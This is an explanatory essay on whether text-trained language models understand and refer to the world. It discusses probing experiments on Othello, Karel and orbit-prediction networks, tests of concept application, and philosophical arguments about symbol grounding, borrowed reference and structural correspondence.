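Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a square on the board is occupied. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. With activations of 1.2 and 0.4, multipliers of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is yes. Real probes use hundreds or thousands of activations. If a probe's output is correct for inputs it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the property.

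That information may be only a record of the input, from which a powerful probe works out the property by itself, so researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also contain the information without using it. To test this, researchers change the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the output changes to match.

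### The Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colour of a disc depends on the moves that came after it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. In unfamiliar games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second copy, trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still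 made errors only 0.02% of the time on those games, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained a probe for each square to read off whether it was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board, compared with 26.2% for probes on an untrained network. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every move the network wrongly included or left out. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors by this standard, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could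 not have been recalling a similar game.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells a story in which Kenneth Li, the lead researcher, compares the network to a crow. The crow listens to people playing Othello behind a window and begins to call out legal moves. Someone looks at its perch and finds the current board laid out in two kinds of seed. When the person rearranges a few seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only on the rearranged board. It would be hard to argue that this crow was just repeating sounds.

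In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work well. Interventions also become simpler, because adding the "mine" direction to the activations for an empty square is enough to change the predicted moves (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

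Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They also compared the models' activations and found very similar layouts of the board. Yuan and Søgaard present this similarity as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. It is good evidence that the layout comes from the game records and isn't a quirk of one network. But similarity between networks trained on the same records doesn't connect any of them to a physical board, so it bears on competence more than on reference.

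When Yuan and Søgaard's models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6% for those trained on random games and to 22–37% for those trained on the much smaller collection of championship games.

### Good predictions from a poor model of the world

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave networks that could already predict Othello moves a small extra task, in which every board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. The transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models, scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one that had never been trained on Othello. Four other types of network improved with Othello training,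 but all five became worse at giving different labels to different boards.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to write out the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This is unsurprising given the loss function, because telling apart two boards that allow the same moves does not improve the prediction of the next move.

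The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that the network's activations contain information about the board and that this information affects the next move. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network makes little use of it for other purposes. Similarly, a commuter may always know the next turn but be unable to sketch a map of the route.

Vafa and colleagues found a starker gap with planets. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

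F = G·m₁m₂ ÷ r²

When they trained the same network further to predict this force, its predictions were poor. They looked for the formula that best described those predictions and got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and didn't include the distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens didn't indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout during training. It never learned it accurately, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise to make it robust.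 It then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces.

So a network trained to predict the next position can learn nonsense, ellipses or forces, depending on its design. This undermines any general claim that predictors can't find the laws behind their data. But Liu and colleagues restricted the network's input because they knew that, in Newtonian physics, the next position depends only on the last few. Developers of language models can't build in such a precise restriction, because nobody knows the equivalent law for text.

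### Programs, and a near-test of the Java argument

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard came close to carrying out Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment. They used a simplified form of Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and trained a language model from scratch to predict the text, without any post-training.

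In the text, each program followed five pairs of grids that showed where everything was before and after the program ran. These pairs serve the same purpose as the unit tests that Bender and Koller count as partial grounding, so the experiment can't refute their claim about a learner that sees only code. But Jin and Rinard's model learned to use the examples without the special equipment that Bender and Koller thought a learner would need. Given five new pairs, it wrote a program that produced the right result for all of them 92.4% of the time.

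The training text never showed the grid partway through a program, so as the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's current position and direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The best probe was 82.3% accurate on a combined measure of the three. In the second half of training, this accuracy rose in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

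Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe had learned to trace the robot's path. They did this by changing what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they gave every command a new meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would have gone under these false meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have learned the false meanings as easily as the original probe learned the true ones.

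| Type of probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the true meanings, so the activations contain more than a list of commands. But the two-layer probe reached 76.1% even when all the meanings were false, which suggests that it computed much of the answer itself. The smaller drop for swapped directions matters less, because swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path. The programs also had no loops or conditions, which are much of what makes real code hard to follow.

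Within these limits, the result is evidence against premise 3 of the argument from form as it applies to ordinary text. The model had examples of what programs do at the start and the end, and by learning to predict the next token, it picked up something about what happens in between.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings are signs of understanding, in the sense of seeing connections. They distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting different things through facts, and tracking those facts as they change. Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a rule that explains them.

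Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model received its name, an indirect description, text in another language or a photograph. Other bridges activated it less strongly. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model turned every conversation to the bridge, and even named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

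Researchers find such patterns by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large list. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a continuing debate about whether the model itself uses these patterns. The intervention is good evidence that the bridge pattern has an effect. But Claude 3 Sonnet had also learned from pictures and been through post-training, so we can't tell from it what predicting text can do by itself.

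As evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, they cite experiments that trace how a model recalls a fixed fact, such as the city the bridge is in. They also cite the Othello networks, which update their representation of the board with every move.

The evidence for principled understanding is the most detailed, but it comes from the system least like a chatbot. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 becomes 126 − 113, or 13. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

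The researchers took the network apart to find out what had changed. It had learned to turn each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full circle, and to add the angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A turn of 126 steps around a circle of 113 ends at the same point as a turn of 13, so the count starts again at 0 automatically. One circle doesn't separate 13 clearly from 12 or 14, so the network did the calculation on several circles at different speeds and combined the results. Nobody had taught it this method, but it found it only when the training procedure also penalised large weights, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions. A low loss on the training sums was not enough, because the network had already achieved that by memorising them.

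Large models add ordinary numbers less elegantly. To add 36 and 59, one mechanism in Claude 3.5 estimates that the answer is near 92, and another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. This differs from the method schools teach, but it isn't copying, because it works for sums that weren't in the model's training data.

Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms and find them throughout language models. Even the Othello network seems to rely on many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. In their view, people look for a few simple principles because they can't work with a thousand rules of thumb at once, but a language model can. They conclude that models have a kind of understanding very different from ours.

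Rules of thumb that give the same answer in familiar cases may give different answers in unusual ones, and a crude method can override a sound one. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if it said something absurd, such as that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms responded to the content. People have the same weakness. Finding the right mechanism in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the right answer.

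### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams depend on this kind of regularity. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal a misunderstanding. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept it tests.

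Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When judging whether something was an example of the concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

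These are high failure rates for concepts the models could define. But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't establish how often people would fail on the same items. They address this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Some items were also open to dispute, such as those where experts judged whether internet forum posts showed a particular psychological bias. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

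Another result suggests that training makes a difference. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example of a concept and later asked the same models whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means answers no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1, despite being so consistent, was no better than the other models at applying concepts.

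The children in Berko's experiment had the opposite difficulty. They could say "wugs", but few four-year-olds could have explained how English forms plurals. Children generally use a concept long before they can define it, whereas a language model has read many definitions of "haiku" and can define the word even if it knows little else about it. A good definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a child. It makes more sense to test whether models can apply concepts, and even these models did so correctly most of the time.

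Other tests show models relying on shortcuts. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant statements to school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of some models fell by more than 60 percentage points. A more recent test is harder to pass by recalling familiar problems. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described worlds with different laws of physics to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force is mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The models had to work out the rules from everyday descriptions, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.

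The models completed all the steps in 6 of 15 trials in that world, in 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and in none of 15 in an invented world with new laws in four areas of physics. In the invented world, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to a formula from real physics. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported none.

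With 15 trials per world, 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 65%, and newer models have since appeared. Still, copying alone would not explain why these models got the direction of change right in an invented world. They also fell back on the old formulas, which they would not have done if they had fully grasped the new rules. They seem to have worked out the new rules but applied them unreliably, with what they had learned from human text biasing them towards the familiar answer.

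### Can models only pass on what people already know?

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) group language models with writing, libraries and search engines as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others have discovered. They argue that discovering something new requires a different process, in which a person tests ideas against the world and revises them. They call language models "efficient imitation engines" and predict that the models will do badly on tasks that require innovation.

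In one of these tasks, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. People associate the lid with a sleeve, but only the pot would protect the person's hand. For comparison, Yiu and colleagues also asked which object goes best with the sleeve, and the expected answer was the lid.

| Who took the test | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would do its job? |
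|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people on the first question. They did much worse than even the children on the second question, and tended to choose the lid.

The other task uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some machines need one blicket, and others need two. A child who discovers that a red block and a blue block light up the machine only when both are on it can start by trying pairs on the next machine. Even four-year-olds who were free to experiment found out which blocks were blickets. Yiu and colleagues gave several language models written descriptions of what the children had done and seen, but the models did poorly on questions such as whether the red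 block was a blicket.

In this second task, the children chose their own experiments and watched the results, while the models reasoned from a written record of somebody else's experiments, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the difference in information. The coffee question is fairer because people and models chose from the same options. But both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The plant pot answer was also published years ago, so a new test would need new objects.

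More fundamentally, the contrast between imitation and innovation can't show that models only imitate. Yiu and colleagues suggest that if a model has an ability, this is a sign that the ability can be acquired by imitation, and that if it lacks one, the ability may require innovation. This is a reasonable way to study which abilities human culture can pass on. But if a model had chosen the plant pot, the rule would have classified that ability as one that can be acquired by imitation.

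Imitation and innovation can also occur in a single act. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. The observers learned the task by watching, but when their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead, which was easier.

Yiu and colleagues also use a more demanding definition of innovation, as producing something both new and useful, and there is now a clear case that meets it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after its release, following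 several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the training text contained no proof to copy.

The proof doesn't show what imitation can achieve by itself. Models like Claude also learn from rewards for checkable results, and mathematics is ideal for this training. Claude also had an expert guide, Alpöge, who directed the approach until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell how much of the result came from predicting human text, from rewards or from Alpöge. But the proof does rule out the claim that a system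 which learned mostly by imitation can only return what people have already written.

A proof requires no knowledge of hot cups or musical machines, so Yiu and colleagues could still make a narrower claim, that models can't discover how unfamiliar physical things work. Researchers could test this fairly by letting a post-trained model and its base model choose their own experiments on a new machine, as the four-year-olds did. If only the post-trained model succeeded, that would suggest that prediction alone was not enough. If both succeeded, the children's advantage in the original study would seem to come from being allowed to experiment.

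## Can words learned only from text refer to things?

A network that keeps track of an Othello board has some competence at the game, but its activations might still not be about any board. Similarly, a critic can accept everything a chatbot says about opening coconuts and still hold that its word "coconut" refers to nothing, because the model learned the word only from text. This is the argument from form, and two thought experiments about earlier computer programs illustrate the problem behind it.

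### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes how people outside pass characters in through one window, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up their shapes in the rule book and passes the characters it prescribes out through another. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he runs one and still doesn't understand Chinese.

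The example shows that someone can follow rules for producing good Chinese without understanding it, but not that nothing in the room understands. Searle does the work of a computer's processor, and people who think a chatbot understands don't mean that its chips do. The usual reply is that any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rules and baskets. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand. But he would know this partly from the absence of felt understanding. He also couldn't say which character means "rice", and that is a problem of reference.

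The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this second problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word they look up is defined only in other characters they don't understand. Harnad asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", and called this the symbol grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) restates his point by saying that the symbols in a book mean nothing to the book.

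*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad's own solution was to connect a basic set of words to sensory experience and build the meanings of other words by combining them. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by seeing them can learn "zebra" from a description.

The dictionary example shows that definitions can't be a learner's only source of meaning. It shows less about language models, because most of their training text isn't definitions. What people write in weather reports and recipes depends on the weather and on how food cooks. Harnad was also criticising programs that move symbols around by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would help solve the problem.

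Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that networks have the same problem in another form. The rows of numbers that a language model computes with, called vectors, seem no better connected to the world than Harnad's symbols. They also doubt his solution. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse connects one representation to another, and something still has to make the image an image of a horse. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

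| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what a conversation partner means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a word directly to what it is about. Other kinds of grounding connect the word to further representations, which need grounding of their own. So whether a text-only model can refer to things is a separate question from whether it has anything like sight or touch.

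### Borrowing a reference

People talk about Aristotle although nobody alive has met him. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of use. Those who knew Aristotle used the name for him, others learned it from them, and each generation passed it on. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to language models.

In one thought experiment, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to walk in the shape of the same sentence, their trail wouldn't be about anybody, because it would have no history leading back to Peano, as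 Luke's use of the name does.

The same goes for words for kinds of thing. Most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has made a mistake, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who invented this example, also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition from water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water". But their words referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it.

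Mandelkern and Linzen's case can be put as an argument:

1. What a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a community, and a user needs no experience of the thing and hardly any true beliefs about it.
2. The words in a language model's training text have such histories.
3. Anyone or anything that belongs to the community inherits the reference of its words.
4. Language models belong to the community.
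5. Therefore their words refer.

If premises 1 and 2 are right, the argument from form is wrong about the training text, which consists of words that already refer to things, whether or not the model can detect what those things are. Premise 4 is the weak one. Mandelkern and Linzen find it plausible because models converse in ordinary ways, but they leave it open.

The main objection is that borrowing a name requires an intention. On Kripke's account, the borrower has to intend to use the name for the same person as before, so someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that history matters but holds that speakers' intentions matter too. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech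 communities, but they don't claim that models have even this minimal intention.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it well, and writes "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that he refers to Peano, but that may be because Izzy is a person who wants to leave his chamber. The case is better evidence that reference doesn't require the senses than that models have everything it does require.

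The philosopher Steffen Koch defends a version of Kripke's account for names in model output. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which reviews the debate about language models, objects that a chain of use can connect a name to its bearer without explaining how a model selects among everything it associates with the name. "Paris" has chains leading to a French city, a town in Texas and a Trojan prince, and something inside the model has to determine which one a given sentence is about.

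### Libraries, photocopiers and invented names

A model's words might also refer to things even if the model itself does not, like the words in a library's books. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea from Gopnik's view of language models as cultural technologies. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a faulty photocopier, which copies it, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy. Lederman and Mahowald call such reference derivative, because it depends on what the biographer meant.

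Unlike a photocopier, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can have derivative meaning too. A program that replaces the name in one sentence with a name from another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program copies the words and reliably preserves the form of the sentence. A program that draws single words at random might print the same sentence by luck, but then only the words would refer, and the sentence as a whole would have no meaning. Language models are more like the first program, since they write intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

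The library view can explain far more than it first seems to, but Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so there was no existing reference to copy.

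They consider whether the reference might have come from the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and find difficulties with each suggestion. For example, if a random process had generated the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would apparently still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody had meant anything by the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. According to interpretationism, a philosophical theory, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Anyone who finds that theory at all plausible should therefore count such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

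The evidence is modest. A defender of the library view can answer that "the Committee of Public Safety" refers derivatively and that the new name refers to whoever fits the description. This answer is harder to give for Lederman and Mahowald's other case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because no earlier text was about that picture. The two expected models to manage this but had not tested how reliably models do it.

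### Meaning from the relations between concepts

Some philosophers and psychologists think the argument from form starts with the wrong account of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A treaty remains in force after someone burns the paper. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used the two phrases for centuries without knowing this, so the phrases can't have had the same meaning for them.

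Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, or be bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet people recognise each one as a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment, so when credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

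Text contains information about these roles because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. Whether a model recovers the roles by learning to predict text is an empirical question, and they think models' success on tasks that depend on relations between concepts shows that it partly does.

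This is a good account of how a learner could become competent from text alone. It doesn't settle the question of reference, because "water" had the same role in people's thinking on Earth and Twin Earth but referred to different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "but", whose role may be all the meaning they have. Piantadosi and Hill themselves treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for "water" and hardly at all for "justice".

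### Matching the structure of text to the structure of the world

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard goes further and argues that relations between words can help establish what they refer to. People talk about the world, so the patterns in what they say partly mirror it. If the pattern in a model's vectors is similar enough to a pattern in the world, it should be possible to match the two. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses this reply to the octopus thought experiment.

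Suppose a model has vectors for three colour words, which we know only as A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 2, from A to C is 5, and from B to C is 6. A camera has recorded three colours, and on a suitable scale red is 2 from orange and 5 from blue, while orange is 6 from blue. Of the six ways to pair the words with the colours, only the one that makes A "red", B "orange" and C "blue" preserves all the distances. We can find this pairing without anyone pointing to a colour and naming it. If the distances had all been equal, every pairing would have fitted, and we couldn't have told which was right.

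Real vectors match much less neatly. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how text-trained models arrange colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found modest but statistically significant similarities. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, compared models with brain scans of people reading *Harry Potter*. They used about 950 known pairs of scans and words to find the rotation that best lined the two up, then tested it on other words. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates, out of 1,291, about 25% of the time. Guessing would achieve less than 1%, and an older kind of word vector achieved about 6%. Because the method used known pairs, the result doesn't show that alignment works without them.

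Even a perfect match might prove very little. The mathematician Max Newman explained why in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Let W be a set of n words and R a relation between them, such as "is close to". Take any other set S with n members, which could be spoons, planets or dead emperors. Pair each word w with a different member f(w) of S, in any way you like, and define a relation R′ on S:

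R′ holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b.

The words and the spoons now have the same structure. The procedure works for any set of the right size, so saying that *some* relation among the spoons matches the relation among the words tells us only how many spoons there are. Shared structure therefore can't be enough for reference, since colour words don't refer to spoons.

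One way to answer Newman is to specify the relations before looking for a match. The relation R′ was made up to fit. How similar colours look to people doesn't depend on any language model, so the vectors could easily have failed to match it. Li and colleagues defend their result on these grounds, because they compared nearest neighbours among the vectors with nearest neighbours among the brain responses. Specifying the relations first makes the match a real discovery, but doesn't make the vectors refer to anything. Williams points out that the vectors may match the colours only because they match the way people use colour words, which has a similar structure to the colours. The vectors might then represent facts about words rather than colours.

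Williams therefore requires that the system use the match and that the match explain its success at some task. Many philosophers accept some form of this constraint. It means that the model's processing has to depend on the internal relations that match the world. Someone could match the slightly different hues of your neurons to things around you, but your brain doesn't respond to the hues, so they represent nothing. The system's success also has to depend on how well those relations fit the things outside. If distances between the states of a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, the match wouldn't help the frog catch anything.

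There is some evidence for the first part. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how language models name capital cities and found that they add roughly the same vector whatever the country. When the researchers added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" while the model was processing "China", it pushed the model towards "Beijing". With "Somalia", it pushed the model towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. But where it works, the relation between the vectors affects what the model writes.

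The second part depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because people still write that.

### What training makes a model answerable to

Williams and Coelho Mollo and Millière both look for the task in the system's history. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it evolved to do so because they were usually food, so it has made a mistake when it swallows a pellet. The same reasoning gives Coelho Mollo and Millière an argument about a model's internal states, as opposed to the words it prints:

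1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing through causal links and has acquired, through selection or learning, a function that depends on getting the thing right.
2. A language model's states have causal links to the world through the people who wrote its training text.
3. Training that rewards true answers gives the states such a function.
4. Therefore the states of a model trained in this way can be about things in the world.

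Premise 1 mentions a function to allow for error. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents what is there if it fires when there is no edge.

In support of premise 2, they point out that most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any and depend entirely on what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model also depends on testimony that has passed through many people.

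Premise 3 is harder to defend. Pretraining rewards matching the text, so by itself it supports the reading on which "Warsaw" is still a success. Training on human preferences is different, because developers usually tell raters to prefer truthful answers. But if the raters hadn't heard about Kraków, they would reward "Warsaw" as well, and a critic could say that the model's function is to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière anticipate this objection and argue that a function can concern the world even if the system often gets it wrong. For example, prey animals bolt at many harmless noises, but their alarm still represents predators.

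Rewards for checkable results, which became common after they wrote, make a stronger case in a narrower area, because such rewards don't depend on what anyone believes. They think even pretraining may be enough for some games, because the best way to predict Othello moves is to get the state of the board right. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more confident about language models in general. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, including matching structure and a history of selection, and argue that models meet all of them. But the Kraków case shows that it isn't enough for training to be a kind of selection, because it also matters what the training selects for.

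Lederman and Mahowald object that models trained without human feedback produce text that seems just as meaningful as text from models trained with it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that post-training creates all of a model's reference. It is less of a problem if we distinguish what a model's words refer to from what its internal states refer to. "Warsaw" in a base model's output can refer to Warsaw because people have called the Polish capital by that name for centuries, even if nothing inside the model has any function beyond predicting the word.

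### Referential grounding and the three questions

The words of text-only models probably do refer to things, since even an accidental photocopy can refer. The case that their internal states refer is weak for a base model and stronger for one whose training rewarded it for being right about something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey on a related question, conducted before most of this literature appeared. About half of the respondents, who work on language processing, agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

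People refer to things they know only from reading. For nearly everyone, examples include Peano, the Andromeda galaxy and the inside of a nuclear reactor. People blind from birth also talk about colours. People can know about such things as well as refer to them. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge as well as direct experience can. A historian who works out from letters and tax records when a village was abandoned knows something about the village without having been there.

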